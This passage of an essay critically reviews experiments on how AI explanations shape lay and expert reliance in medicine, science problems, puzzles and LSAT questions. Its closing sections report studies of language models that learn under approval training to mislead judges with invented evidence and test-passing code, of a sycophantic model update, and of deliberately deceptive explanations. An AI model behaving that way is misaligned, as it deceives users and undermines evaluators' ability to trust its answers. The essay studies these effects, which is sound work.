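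Three dermatologists also rated the explanations for correctness and informativeness. When the AI was right but its explanation was poor, people gained about 9 points more from rationales than from similar cases, and about 11 more than from heat maps. Zewe's MIT News article, *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, describes this as non-experts finding vague or generic explanations more convincing. That goes somewhat beyond the data, because the researchers classed an explanation as poor if it was either uninformative or incorrect. The comparison does show that poor rationales, unlike poor heat maps, still influenced people.

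Rationales also weakened the link between people's confidence and their accuracy when the AI was wrong, which makes the errors harder to correct later.

### How accurate the AI must be for rationales to help

Marzyeh Ghassemi, one of the researchers, told MIT News that a wrong prediction hurt non-experts more than a right one helped them. They did better overall only because the AI was right so often. If the AI were inaccurate enough, adding rationales would do them more harm than good.

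If *p* is the share of outputs that are right, rationales change accuracy by 13.4*p* − 21.1(1 − *p*) points, and bare predictions change it by 8.6*p* − 14.6(1 − *p*). Rationales raise accuracy by 4.8 points more than bare predictions do when the AI is right, and lower it by 6.5 points more when the AI is wrong. The two are equal when 4.8*p* = 6.5(1 − *p*), which gives *p* = 6.5/11.3, or about 58%.

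| | AI right 50% of the time | 58% | 70% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change with bare predictions | −3.0 | −1.1 | +1.6 | +6.3 |
| Change with rationales | −3.9 | −1.1 | +3.1 | +10.0 |

At the break-even point, bare predictions and rationales both leave people less accurate than they would be alone. Bare predictions help only when the AI is right more than 63% of the time, and rationales only when it is right more than 61%. So on these figures, if an AI is accurate enough to help lay people, rationales give them higher average accuracy than bare predictions do.

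This calculation assumes that the effects stay constant as the AI's accuracy changes, which nobody has tested. People who see more errors may become suspicious and follow the AI less, but only if they notice the errors, and lay people often can't. Nourani, King and Ragan tested an image classifier with explanations in *The Role of Domain Expertise in User Trust* (2020). When errors came early, people who knew the subject lost trust, while novices kept relying on the classifier too much because they could not detect its errors. The assumption may therefore hold better for lay people than for experts, at least when nobody tells them the right answers. But a less accurate AI would also make different errors, some of which could be much more obvious than those in the experiment.

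The 58% figure is also very imprecise. The data are compatible with rationales adding only 1 point when the AI is right and subtracting 10 when it is wrong, which would raise the break-even point to 91%.

Average accuracy is a poor goal for a melanoma check. If accepting a wrong output does ten times as much harm as rejecting a right one, the break-even point becomes 65/69.8, or about 93%. An AI that was right 83% of the time, like the one in the experiment, would then do lay people more harm than good, with or without rationales. This is a rough guide because the harm depends on whether the error is missing a melanoma, which can be fatal, or mistaking a harmless mole for one, which usually means an unnecessary appointment.

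With the AI, people's accuracy rose by 11.1 points on harmless moles but by only 0.5 points on melanomas, a change indistinguishable from zero. A tool with this effect on the public might prevent many needless visits to the doctor, but the experiment gives no evidence that it would catch more cancers.

### Whether the physicians resisted wrong suggestions

The 153 primary care physicians had a much harder task, which was to look at 12 photographs of skin conditions and type up to three possible diagnoses for each. Most of the photographs showed eczema, a rash called pityriasis rosea, Lyme disease or a rare skin lymphoma. Without the AI, the physicians' first diagnosis was right 11.5% of the time. With it, their accuracy rose by 21.5 percentage points. When the AI was wrong, no kind of explanation changed their accuracy much. Xu and colleagues concluded that expertise acts as a "cognitive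 firewall", because doctors test an explanation against what they already know, while lay people use it to form an opinion.

Doctors may be harder to mislead than lay people, but this result is weak evidence for it. A wrong suggestion can lower accuracy only by replacing a right answer, and the physicians had only 11.5% right to begin with. Lay people lost about 30% of their right answers to wrong suggestions with rationales. If the physicians had lost the same share, their accuracy would have fallen by only 3.5 points, to 8%.

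The experiment was too small to detect a drop of that size. If the groups were equal in size, about 19 physicians for each kind of explanation answered before seeing the AI's suggestions, and each received two or three wrong suggestions, for a total of about 48. At their usual accuracy, the physicians' initial answers would have been right in only five or six of those cases.

Accuracy also misses most of the ways a wrong suggestion could mislead a physician. Suppose she mistakes a photograph of pityriasis rosea for ringworm, and the AI then convinces her that it is Lyme disease. Her accuracy is unchanged because both diagnoses are wrong. The lay people's task, however, had only two possible answers, so every wrong suggestion that changed someone's mind lowered accuracy. To compare the groups fairly, one would need to know how often the physicians adopted the AI's wrong diagnosis.

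### Medical students as a comparison group

Because the two tasks differed, the researchers also gave the physicians' task to 320 medical students. This is a better comparison because both groups saw the same kinds of cases and could give the same range of answers. The students relied on the AI more than the physicians did, whether the AI was right or wrong. Columbia DBMI described the students as "noticeably more deferential" to incorrect advice.

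Xu and colleagues measured this by counting "deferential" participants, who were wrong on every case that the AI got wrong. After adjusting for age, experience and other differences, the share of deferential participants was 6.7 percentage points lower among physicians than among students (95% confidence interval 0.4 to 13.0). People in either group who rated their knowledge of skin disease higher were also less likely to be deferential, by 7.3 percentage points. This fits the idea that knowing the subject offers some protection beyond that of being a qualified doctor.

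Unfortunately, the measure confuses deference with lack of skill. Consider a physician who ignores the AI completely and is right 11.5% of the time. Her chance of getting all of the two or three relevant cases wrong is about 74%, so she would probably count as deferential without having followed the AI once. If a student who ignored it was right 8% of the time, his chance would be 81%. The gap between these two imaginary people is as large as the one that the researchers found between the real groups. (The 8% is invented, but students would presumably do somewhat worse than physicians.)

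The same problem affects another finding. Deferential lay participants had been right 65.8% of the time before seeing the AI, compared with 72.5% for other lay participants. Xu and colleagues infer that the people who most need help are also the easiest to mislead. This is plausible, but people who are bad at judging moles will more often misjudge the two cases the AI got wrong, even on their own, so some gap would appear even if nobody followed the AI.

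The student comparison is therefore consistent with the expected result but not conclusive. The researchers could strengthen it by using the answers they already have to count how often each group switched to the AI's wrong diagnosis.

### Seeing the AI's answer first

Half of the participants in each group answered before seeing the AI's output and could then revise their answer. The other half saw the output first, then reconsidered their answer with it hidden. Xu and colleagues wrote in the preprint's abstract that showing the output first led to worse outcomes for both groups when the AI was wrong. Columbia DBMI likewise reports that clinicians became noticeably more likely to defer.

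The data are less clear. Final accuracy differed little between the two orders, by half a point among lay people and two points among physicians, and neither difference was significant. The share of deferential lay people was 8.4 points higher on average when the AI came first, but the increase was not significant for any kind of explanation (p = 0.07 to 0.17). Among physicians, the biggest increase was 19 points, with rationales, but it fell to 12 points (p = 0.15) after adjustment for other differences between the participants. In the journal abstract, which Stanford University's *All Publications* reproduces, the researchers write more cautiously that showing the AI first "may lead to stronger anchoring bias", a tendency to stay close to the first answer one sees.

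The result for physicians is still worth following up, because their apparent resistance to errors came from those who had answered first. If seeing a rationale first does make physicians more deferential, the "firewall" would protect them only when they had already formed a view. However, other research cited in the radiology experiment described below found that diagnostic suggestions helped doctors more when they came before the doctors' own first ideas than after. Asking people for their own answer first is a promising remedy for overreliance, but this experiment does not show that it works.

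### Radiologists and step-by-step rationales

Radiologists working in their own field are a better test of expertise than family doctors looking at unfamiliar rashes, because they get most cases right and so have more to lose. In 2026, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, reported an experiment with 101 US radiologists who had 13.6 years of medical experience on average. Each diagnosed 20 real patients from a short description and at least one scan. One group had no AI. The others saw advice from GPT-4 in one of three formats:

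- The standard output gave a single diagnosis, with little or no explanation.
- The differential diagnosis listed five possibilities in order of likelihood, with a short justification for each.
- The step-by-step version gave one diagnosis and set out the findings that supported it.

The step-by-step text counts as a rationale here rather than a reasoning trace, because in the published example the diagnosis comes first and the justification follows.

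| | Standard output | Differential diagnosis | Step-by-step rationale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of cases in which the AI's first diagnosis was right | 75% | 65% | 80% |
| Change in radiologists' accuracy compared with no AI | +5.0 points | +2.5 points | +12.2 points |
| How often they followed a right diagnosis | 81–90% | 75–88% | 91–94% |
| How often they followed a wrong diagnosis | 25–31% | 63–80% | 30% |

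(The ranges cover cases in which the explanation was correct and cases in which it was not. GPT-4 never gave a correct step-by-step explanation for a wrong diagnosis.)

Only the 12.2-point gain was statistically significant. The step-by-step group also did 7.2 points better than the standard-output group (p = 0.04). Spitzer and colleagues conclude that seeing the reasoning helped radiologists spot and correct the AI's errors.

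But the step-by-step group also received better advice, because asking GPT-4 to explain its reasoning changed some of its diagnoses, and it got 16 of the 20 cases right instead of 15. One extra correct case can raise a group's accuracy by up to 5 points, which is most of the 7.2 points. To remove this advantage, Spitzer and colleagues looked only at cases that GPT-4 got right in all three formats or wrong in all three. In those cases, accuracy was 94.0% with step-by-step rationales, 95.8% with differential diagnoses and 89.6% with the standard output, and the step-by-step version had no significant advantage.

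Spitzer and colleagues point out that this check discards many of the cases in which the AI's advice made the most difference. In another analysis, they kept every case and adjusted for whether the diagnosis and the explanation were correct. The step-by-step group still did better than the standard-output group (p = 0.016). The two checks give different results, and with only 20 cases it is hard to tell which is more reliable.

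The figures for wrong diagnoses are a better test of the proposed mechanism, that the reasoning helped radiologists catch errors. If it had, they should have followed wrong diagnoses less often with step-by-step rationales than with the standard output. They followed them 30% of the time with the rationales and 25% to 31% of the time with the standard output. The formats were wrong about different cases, so small differences mean little, but the figures show no sign of the improvement that the researchers describe. The advantage of the rationales seems to have come from correct advice, which the step-by-step group received more often and followed slightly more often.

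Radiologists followed far fewer wrong diagnoses when given step-by-step rationales than when given a differential, a list of five possible diagnoses. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five seems complete, so doctors stop looking for a diagnosis that is not on it.

These results seem to conflict with those of Xu and colleagues, whose physicians gained least from rationales, which raised their accuracy by 17.7 points, compared with 25.8 for predictions alone. Zewe therefore reports that clinicians performed best when they saw only the prediction. But the difference between the two gains could easily be due to chance (p = 0.2 or more), so the results may not conflict.

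If the difference between the two groups is real, it could be due to the material they were given. GPT-4's rationales for the radiologists referred to facts in the written case, such as masses in the liver or years of blindness in one eye. A radiologist can confirm those facts at once and ask whether they support the diagnosis. The family doctors had only a photograph, and the rationales they saw described visual features that they may have found as hard to judge as the diagnosis.

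Rationales had one benefit for the family doctors, whose confidence matched their accuracy better with rationales (a correlation of 0.49) than without any AI (0.08). Lay people's confidence became less informative when the AI was wrong, so the two groups seemed to differ here, although they were doing different tasks.

### Experts can be misled too

The radiologists in that experiment followed at least a quarter of the wrong diagnoses in every format. Some of them would have made the same mistakes without the advice, but the figures suggest that radiologists are susceptible to bad advice.

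*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch et al., 2023) is a clearer test because it gave the same task to people with different amounts of experience. In the study, 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. When the suggestion was right, radiologists at every level of experience gave the correct rating about 80% of the time. When it was wrong, accuracy fell to 20% among inexperienced radiologists and 46% among very experienced ones.

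This is better evidence than the dermatology experiment that experience protects people from wrong suggestions, because the groups did equally well with right suggestions, so wrong ones could lower each group's accuracy by the same amount. The protection is incomplete, since even the very experienced radiologists misread more than half of the mammograms with wrong suggestions. The researchers did not compare different explanations, so the experiment does not show whether a rationale would have made the radiologists more or less accurate.

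Xu and colleagues cite an earlier skin-cancer experiment, *Human–computer collaboration for skin cancer recognition* (Tschandl and colleagues, 2020), as agreeing with theirs. It did find that the least experienced clinicians gained the most from good AI support, but it also found that a faulty AI could mislead clinicians at every level, including experts. Together, these experiments suggest that domain expertise reduces overreliance but does not eliminate it, and that the size of the reduction depends heavily on the task.

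### Wrong explanations for right answers

An explanation can be wrong even when the answer is right. GPT-4 might correctly diagnose a tumour but cite a feature that the scan doesn't show. In *The Impact of Imperfect XAI on Human-AI Decision-Making*, Morrison and colleagues (2024) asked 136 people with different levels of expertise to identify bird species with an AI's help. They varied whether the AI's explanations were correct and how assertively they were worded. How participants relied on the AI depended on their expertise and on whether the explanations were correct.

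Expertise could be a disadvantage in such cases. Suppose an AI correctly identifies a bird as a herring gull but says that it has black legs. A birdwatcher knows that a herring gull's legs are pink, so she may reject the correct answer because of the error in the explanation. A novice doesn't notice the error and accepts the answer.

In the radiology experiment, radiologists who saw the standard output followed 90% of correct diagnoses when the explanation was also correct and 81% when it was wrong. With differential diagnoses, the figures were 88% and 75%. With step-by-step rationales, however, they followed slightly more of the correct diagnoses when the explanation was wrong (94%) than when it was correct (91%). Each figure comes from a different set of cases, so differences in difficulty may explain part of the pattern. Still, the results for the first two formats suggest that an error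 in an explanation can cause an expert to reject a correct answer.

### Experts who reject good advice

Experts may accept fewer wrong AI outputs because they recognise the errors, or because they are reluctant to accept anything from an AI. In *AI Knows Best?*, Eason Chen and colleagues (2025) found signs of such reluctance. They asked 95 people, some of them experienced tutors, to judge whether tutors had praised students appropriately. Participants received advice from GPT-4 models, the best of which had been right about 88% of the time in tests.

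The non-tutors followed the AI more consistently, which raised their accuracy when it was right. The experienced tutors often overrode correct suggestions and so missed much of the benefit. People with the AI did better than people alone but worse than the AI alone. In signal detection terms, the tutors' behaviour looks more like a stricter threshold for accepting suggestions than a better ability to tell correct suggestions from incorrect ones.

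The experiment also compared written explanations with highlighting parts of the text. Written explanations increased overreliance and reduced underreliance, while highlighting did not. Neither form significantly improved performance, and both took people extra time. Like the written explanations, rationales in the dermatology experiment made lay people accept more right and more wrong outputs.

The tutor and mammography results seem to disagree about whether expertise helps, but both are consistent with experts being generally harder to convince. The very experienced radiologists did better because they rejected more wrong suggestions, while the tutors did worse because they rejected too many right ones. Being hard to convince helps when the AI is wrong, but it lowers performance when the AI is right 88% of the time and the expert's own judgement is no better.

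All these experiments compare people who already differed in many ways besides what they knew. Doctors are older than students, and tutors may take professional pride in judging tutoring. Dikmen and Burns (2022) avoided this problem in *The effects of domain knowledge on trust in explainable AI and task performance*. They gave some non-experts access to knowledge from experienced lenders, then asked everyone to invest in a simulated lending market with an AI's help. People with the extra knowledge relied on the AI less when it was wrong and reported trusting it less, but their investments did no better overall.

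This is evidence that learning more about a subject can itself reduce overreliance, even within a single session. It is also encouraging for non-experts like the tenant with the dog, who could learn that contracts often require changes to be in writing. However, overall performance did not improve, so catching more errors does not necessarily lead to better decisions.

### People who know AI but not the subject

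None of these results show what happens when the reader is an expert in AI. Xu and colleagues used a questionnaire on "human-AI collaboration experience", but it measured whether people trusted the system and found it reliable, so someone could score highly without knowing anything about how AI works. Lay people with higher scores were more likely to be deferential, so this is a result about trust.

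*The Who in XAI* (Ehsan, Passi and colleagues, 2024) compared people with and without a background in AI. Participants watched robots fetch supplies for stranded space explorers. The robots did the same things but explained them differently. One gave its reasons in ordinary sentences, one only stated each action, and one showed the numbers its algorithm had assigned to the possible actions, without explaining what they meant.

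Both groups trusted the numbers too much, but for different reasons. People with an AI background associated numbers with logical, algorithmic thinking and assumed they would be useful, even when they could not say what the numbers meant. People without an AI background saw the numbers as a sign that the robot was intelligent because they could not understand them.

AI expertise may therefore change why an explanation seems convincing without making the reader more critical. Results from the nutrition app described earlier also hint at this. All the participants had a background in IT, and most still reported trusting the app when its explanations were empty. But Ehsan and colleagues measured what participants thought of the robots, not whether participants could tell good decisions from bad ones. Their ratings also may not predict behavior, since a machine-learning engineer might think highly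 of a robot's numbers and still refuse to act on them.

Even if someone who understands AI but not the subject distrusted all rationales, she would only accept fewer answers. She still could not tell which were wrong. To separate the effects of AI expertise and domain expertise, an experiment would need four groups judging the same outputs, with AI expertise, domain expertise, both, or neither. Without such an experiment, there is little basis for assuming that teaching people how AI works will help them notice when it is wrong about medicine or law.

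## Experiments with people who cannot check a language model's answer

The lay people in the dermatology experiment could at least look at the mole, but someone who never learned calculus and asks a chatbot to solve an integral can judge the answer only from the chatbot's text. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) tested people in roughly that position and concluded that the usual explanations are "persuasive but not informative". Their own figures do not support this conclusion for reasoning traces.

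### Judging answers to hard science problems

Palod and colleagues showed high-school graduates eight problems in physics, chemistry and mathematics, from a collection based on the entrance exam for India's top engineering colleges. A language model had answered each problem, and four of its eight answers were right. Participants had to say whether each answer was correct, and earned 25 cents for every correct judgement on top of a $3 fee. About 25 people saw each of five versions:

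- the answer only
- the answer with the model's reasoning trace
- the answer with a short summary of the trace, written by a separate model
- the answer with a one-sided rationale, from a model instructed to explain why the answer was correct (even when it wasn't)
- the answer with a two-sided explanation, which gave up to 250 words of reasons why the answer might be right and up to 250 why it might be wrong

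One problem was to find the integral of *x*² cos *x* / (1 + *eˣ*) from −π/2 to π/2, and the model correctly answered π²/4 − 2. Its trace is long and untidy. It introduces a symmetry trick, goes back over whether the trick applies, derives it again and then finishes the calculation. The one-sided rationale gives much the same derivation cleanly, with no sign of doubt. The two-sided explanation also gives the derivation, then lists mistakes that the model had not made but that could have spoiled the result, such as treating an even function as odd or forgetting a factor of one half.

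| What people saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Accuracy | *d′* | *c* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% | 53.1% | 0.16 | −0.18 |
| One-sided rationale | 74.0% | 58.0% | 58.0% | 0.44 | −0.42 |
| Summary of trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 57.5% | 0.39 | −0.22 |
| Reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 60.5% | 0.57 | −0.39 |
| Two-sided explanation | 67.7% | 46.9% | 60.4% | 0.54 | −0.19 |

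(The accuracies come from the paper's appendix and fit the acceptance rates. A table in its main text has slightly different ones. The last two columns follow from the first two by the formulas for discrimination and the acceptance threshold.)

Even the best groups got only 60% of their judgements right, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. People still accepted about half of the wrong answers with every kind of explanation.

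### Whether the explanations informed anyone

Palod and colleagues' main measure is "false trust", the share of accepted answers that were wrong. It was highest, at 47.3%, when people saw no explanation. With one-sided rationales it was lower, at 43.9%, even though people accepted more wrong answers (58.0% against 54.2%), because they also accepted many more right ones. The second column of the table, not false trust, therefore shows whether rationales lead people to accept wrong answers.

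Palod and colleagues say that traces and one-sided rationales make people accept answers regardless of whether they are correct. Both groups did have lower thresholds for accepting an answer than the group that saw only the answer, which fits that claim. But people who saw traces accepted 15 points more of the right answers and practically the same share of the wrong ones. A text that was only persuasive would have raised both shares. Traces also have the highest *d′* in the table, just above two-sided explanations, so on these figures they were persuasive and about as informative as anything else tested.

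People accepted more right answers and rejected more wrong ones with either two-sided explanations or summaries than with the answer only, although the paper claims that only two-sided explanations had this result. With summaries, people accepted 66.0% of right answers and 51.0% of wrong ones, compared with 60.4% and 54.2% with the answer only.

People who saw two-sided explanations accepted 57.3% of all answers, the same share as people who saw only the answer, but more of the answers they accepted were right. The explanations seem to have helped people tell right answers from wrong ones without changing how willing they were to accept an answer, which is what a designer should want if that willingness was reasonable to begin with.

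None of these comparisons is secure, because each group made only about 200 judgements. The difference in *d′* between traces and the answer only is 0.42, with a standard error of about 0.26. Palod and colleagues ran 15 tests comparing two-sided explanations with the other versions, and three of them bear on the headline claims:

- People were more accurate with two-sided explanations than with the answer only (p = 0.032).
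- They accepted fewer wrong answers with two-sided explanations than with one-sided rationales (p = 0.017).
- They did not accept detectably fewer wrong answers with two-sided explanations than with traces (p = 0.14).

The first two results are fragile. The paper gives simpler intervals for the same two differences, and both include zero. For accuracy, the interval runs from 2.6 points worse to 17 points better. The significant results come from regressions that adjust for differences between participants and between problems. This adjustment would normally widen the intervals, but here they are narrower. The paper also does not correct for running 15 tests.

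No reported statistical test compares showing people traces or one-sided rationales with showing them only the answer, so it is untested whether either makes people accept more wrong answers. For one-sided rationales, the difference from showing only the answer is 3.8 points, with a standard error of about 7.

The design also limits the conclusions because four of the eight problems were the same for everybody. Two of those four had wrong answers, so those two problems accounted for half of each group's judgements about wrong answers. One unusually convincing or clumsy text could therefore have shifted the results for its whole group.

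### The readers who could not solve the problem

Before seeing the model's answer, participants said whether they knew the solution, might find it with more time, or could not solve the problem. Those who said they could not solve it are closest to the tenant's position.

| People who could not solve the problem saw | Accuracy | False trust |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 46.7% | 54.3% |
| One-sided rationale | 51.2% | 53.6% |
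| Summary of trace | 57.0% | 48.1% |
| Reasoning trace | 58.9% | 43.9% |
| Two-sided explanation | 56.7% | 45.9% |

With one-sided rationales, these readers were about as accurate as random guessing. The model with *a* and *b* predicts this result when a text is equally convincing for right and wrong answers. Traces did best on both measures, although the paper's discussion singles out two-sided explanations as the way to protect lay readers.

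One possible reason a page of calculus can inform someone who doesn't know calculus is that a trace shows things that need no mathematics to notice, such as a long detour, two results that disagree or an abrupt choice at the end. A one-sided rationale contains no such signs because a model wrote it afterwards to support a given answer. This is speculation, since the experiment did not record what people looked at. Hesitation alone would be a bad guide to whether an answer is wrong, because the trace for the integral contained repeated hesitation and still reached the right answer.

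The pattern was different among people who said they knew the solution. They were 80.0% accurate with the answer only, 79.2% with summaries and 61.5% with two-sided explanations. There were few such cases, but a reader who already knows the answer plausibly gains nothing from 250 words of objections to it.

After each problem, participants also said whether the explanation had helped them understand how the model reached its answer. They said yes for 83.0% of the one-sided rationales and 56.5% of the traces, even though the rationales came from a separate request and had nothing to do with how the model reached its answer.

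A "yes" to that question was very weak evidence that the answer was right. The paper's percentages imply that people found the trace helpful for about 62% of right answers and 51% of wrong ones, a likelihood ratio of 1.2. For one-sided rationales the figures were about 84% and 82%, a ratio of 1.02. If half the answers are right, a reader who finds a trace helpful should raise her belief that the answer is right from 50% to 55%, and a reader who finds a one-sided rationale helpful should raise hers to 51%. Even the small gain from the trace could be due to chance.

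The better version for a designer to choose again depends on how often the AI is right. If it were right 90% of the time and people accepted the same shares of right and wrong answers as in the experiment, they would judge 72% of answers correctly with traces and 66% with two-sided explanations. If accepting a wrong answer also did ten units of harm and rejecting a right one did one unit, the two versions would do about the same harm per 1,000 answers, 765 units with traces and 760 with two-sided explanations. Both would do less harm than showing the answer alone (898) or telling people to ignore the AI (900).

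### Puzzles and law school questions

Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in Human-AI Collaboration*, used tasks that anyone can attempt but few people do well. In two of their three experiments, people solved puzzles like those in intelligence tests, choosing the missing panel in a grid of shapes from eight options.

In the first experiment, 27 people gave an answer, saw the AI's answer, and then saw an explanation of it. They could change their own answer after seeing the AI's answer and again after seeing the explanation, which was either a rationale or a heat map.

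| | Before the AI | After its answer | After its explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 37.0% | 49.8% | 48.8% |
| Confidence (out of 5) | 3.66 | 3.61 | 3.81 |

The AI's answer made people more accurate, but their confidence rose only when they saw the explanation, which did not improve their accuracy further. This is good evidence that an explanation can reassure people without informing them. However, some of the extra confidence could have come from thinking about the puzzle again, because the explanation always came last and nobody took a third look at a puzzle without one.

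People saw on the screen that the AI had been right about 76% of the time. If that held for these puzzles, they would have finished more than 25 points higher by accepting every AI answer. Those least sure of their own answer adopted the AI's 82% of the time, while those who were surest did so 36% of the time.

The second experiment compared groups of 20 people, each given ten puzzles, four of which the AI got wrong. People working alone solved 24.6% of the puzzles. Those who saw the AI's answer solved between 53.5% and 60.5%, and no kind of explanation made a significant difference. Cohen and colleagues also counted how often people rejected the AI's wrong answer and picked the right one. People with rationales did so in 16.2% of cases, and people who saw the model's confidence in each option did so in 37.5%.

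An earlier version of the paper emphasized this gap. It presented a "persuasion paradox", in which rationales make people more confident and more reliant without making them more accurate, and stated without qualification that rationales did worse than confidence scores on the puzzles. The latest version drops the paradox, reports p = 0.055 for the difference in recovery, and says that the differences on the puzzles were not statistically significant.

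The revision is rightly more careful, and there are further reasons for caution. The percentages correspond to 13 and 30 recoveries out of 80 chances each. The p-value is for a test of whether the four groups with AI help differed at all. Comparing the highest group with the lowest after seeing the results exaggerates the gap.

The two groups were also using different AIs. One group saw answers and rationales from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a general-purpose language model, while the other saw answers and confidence scores from DCNet, a neural network built for such puzzles. The researchers chose ten puzzles for each AI so that each would get four wrong. This equalised the number of errors, but not how easy they were to spot or how hard the puzzles were to solve. If DCNet's errors were easier to spot or correct, the group with confidence scores would have recovered more often even if the scores themselves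 made no difference.

Recovery is also a demanding measure for people who cannot do the task. Someone who correctly suspects that the AI's answer is wrong still has seven other panels to choose from, and a wrong choice counts as a failure to recover. Just rejecting a wrong answer would help the tenant a lot, because she could then ask somebody else.

The third experiment used questions from the LSAT law school test, with ChatGPT-5 as the AI. The pattern reversed.

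| What people saw | Followed right answers | Recovered from wrong answers | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Confidence scores | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
| Explanation by human experts | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Rationale by the model | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |

People given the model's rationales followed more of its right answers and recovered from more of its wrong ones than the other groups did. They were the only group more accurate than the AI, which scored 60%. Their advantage in accuracy over each other group is large and statistically significant. The difference in recovery is less certain, because the paper reports the same test result for recovery as for accuracy, and one of the two is presumably a copying error.

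The paper's appendix suggests a simple cause for the reversal. ChatGPT-5 was prompted to write a sentence or two about *each* of the four options and how it related to the argument. If people saw all of this text, they had something to say for or against every option, much as in a two-sided explanation. An earlier version of the paper gave a reasonable but less simple explanation, that readers must make an effort to translate sentences about a grid of shapes back into a picture, whereas a rationale about a verbal argument is already in the right form.

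An LSAT question, like a bar exam question, contains every fact needed to answer it, so a patient reader can check a rationale against the passage line by line. The tenant could not do this because the point about changes in writing was not on her screen. The LSAT result fits the view that explanations help people who can verify them, but it is weak evidence about people who can't.

Confidence scores seem to have been useful only where they tracked accuracy. On the puzzles, DCNet often spread its scores across several options, and its scores were lower when it was wrong. On the LSAT questions, ChatGPT-5 usually gave its choice a very high score, right or wrong, as the earlier version of the paper noted.

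Cohen and colleagues also calculated how accurate the puzzle answers would have been if a rule had decided when to use the AI. The rule accepted DCNet's answer when its top score was more than ten percentage points above the second, and otherwise kept the person's answer. Accuracy would have been 69.5% instead of 60.5%. The whole gain comes from using more of the AI's right answers (95.0%, compared with 75.8% when people decided). The rule would have corrected slightly fewer of the AI's errors than people did (31.2% against 37.5%). The calculation uses answers people had already given, and nobody has tried the rule on new ones. The rule also needs a model whose scores help predict whether its answers are right, and this model's scores did not do that on the LSAT questions.

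### Length, tone and outright deception

A lay reader who learns little from the reasons in a rationale may rely on surface features such as its length. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2025), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, asked people how likely a model's answers to multiple-choice and short-answer questions were to be right. People overestimated the models' accuracy when they read the models' default explanations. Longer explanations made them more confident still, even when the answers were no more accurate. In the terms used earlier, length raised both *a* and *b*.

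The same researchers varied how much doubt an explanation expressed. When the wording matched the model's confidence, so that an answer the model was unsure of came with an explanation that expressed doubt, people's confidence moved closer to the models' real accuracy. People also became better at telling right answers from wrong ones. This held for all three models tested, though the evidence for the second improvement was much weaker for one of them.

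That is one of the more hopeful results for readers who cannot check an answer, because they only need to notice the tone. But Steyvers and colleagues got it by selecting from responses they had already collected, where people had seen matched and unmatched explanations mixed together. Also, the useful information was the model's confidence, which a percentage could have conveyed too, so the reasons in the explanations may have added nothing.

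Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2025) had a language model write honest and deceptive explanations of whether news headlines were true. The deceptive explanations changed people's beliefs more than the honest ones did. They also misled people more than wrong labels without an explanation, so some of the persuasion came from the explanations themselves.

People found an explanation less credible when its logic was invalid, so it deceived them less. A reader who knows nothing about the subject can still spot a conclusion that doesn't follow from its premises. But checking the logic won't expose a valid argument that rests on an invented fact or leaves out an inconvenient clause. Fan, Zhang and Yuan (2026) likewise found in *When AI Persuades* that people trusted wrong answers with deliberately misleading explanations nearly as much as answers with honest explanations.

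Deliberate deception is a different problem from a chatbot being mistaken, but a reader who cannot check the answer is in the same position in both cases. A deceiver would write one-sided rationales for wrong answers like those in the science experiment, but the model wrote them without needing any bad intent, because it was instructed to explain why the answer was correct.

### When people stop saying "I don't know"

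In the science experiment, people could only answer yes or no when asked whether the AI was right. Someone with no idea would have to guess, and would accept about half of the wrong answers without being persuaded. Without an explanation, people accepted 54.2% of the wrong answers, which is roughly what guessing would give. It is therefore hard to tell how many acceptances in any group reflect belief.

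Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) let people answer "I don't know" and found that wrong advice from an AI almost eliminated that answer. This may be the most worrying result of these experiments, because "I don't know" is often a lay reader's best answer. A tenant who knows that she doesn't know the answer will look for an advice centre, but she has no reason to look for one once she has accepted a wrong answer.

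The choice of questions greatly limits what this result shows. The researchers picked questions that the AI gets wrong, so following its advice could only do harm. With an AI that is usually right, some of the people who stopped saying "I don't know" would have gained a correct answer, and on the view that a layperson should defer to a better-informed source, they would have been right to follow the advice. The experiment shows how readily people stop saying "I don't know" when they are given advice, but without correct advice for comparison, it can't show whether they do so less readily when the advice is bad.

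Experiments on explanations could easily let readers answer "I don't know" as well as "yes" or "no". Unlike yes-or-no questions, this would show when a rationale persuades a reader to move from "I don't know" to "yes", and when it usefully warns her, so that she moves from "yes" to "I don't know".

### Whether training on human approval makes errors harder to spot

The explanations discussed so far were fixed texts. But developers train language models partly on people's judgements of the models' answers. This method, called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), could make wrong answers more convincing.

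In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen and colleagues had people judge a model's answers before and after it was trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The answers were to questions about long passages and to programming tasks. The judges had between three and ten minutes for each answer, which was too little time to check it, though they could have done so with more. After training, the model was better at convincing them but no better at the tasks. Their rate of approving wrong answers rose by 24 percentage points on the passages and 18 on the programs.

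Wen and colleagues also reported that, after training, the language model supported its wrong answers about the passages with invented or selectively chosen evidence. Its wrong programs were harder to read and more likely to pass the simple tests that the judges tried. In the model of the reader used earlier, training raised *b* but did not change the share of right answers.

This became the standard evidence for a widespread worry, but it is weaker than it seemed. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2025) reported bugs in the paper's code that made the training unrealistic and unusually easy for the model to exploit. When they corrected one of the experiments, they no longer found support for the original claim. They repeated only part of the work, so their result doesn't show that approval training is harmless.

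Evidence from products is broadly consistent with the original worry. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because it made the model too agreeable. OpenAI said one likely cause was a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The update had also done well in trials with users, so the people rewarding the agreeable answers had not seen them as a fault. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025) trained models to sound warm and empathetic, and found that these models made more errors and agreed more often with users' false beliefs.

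Both cases concern how often a model is wrong or flatters its user. Wen and colleagues claimed that readers became worse at telling right answers from wrong ones, but this was not measured in either case. Palod and colleagues suggest that approval training makes one-sided rationales so persuasive, but they did not compare models trained in different ways. The instruction to argue that the answer was correct would explain the rationales' persuasiveness just as well.

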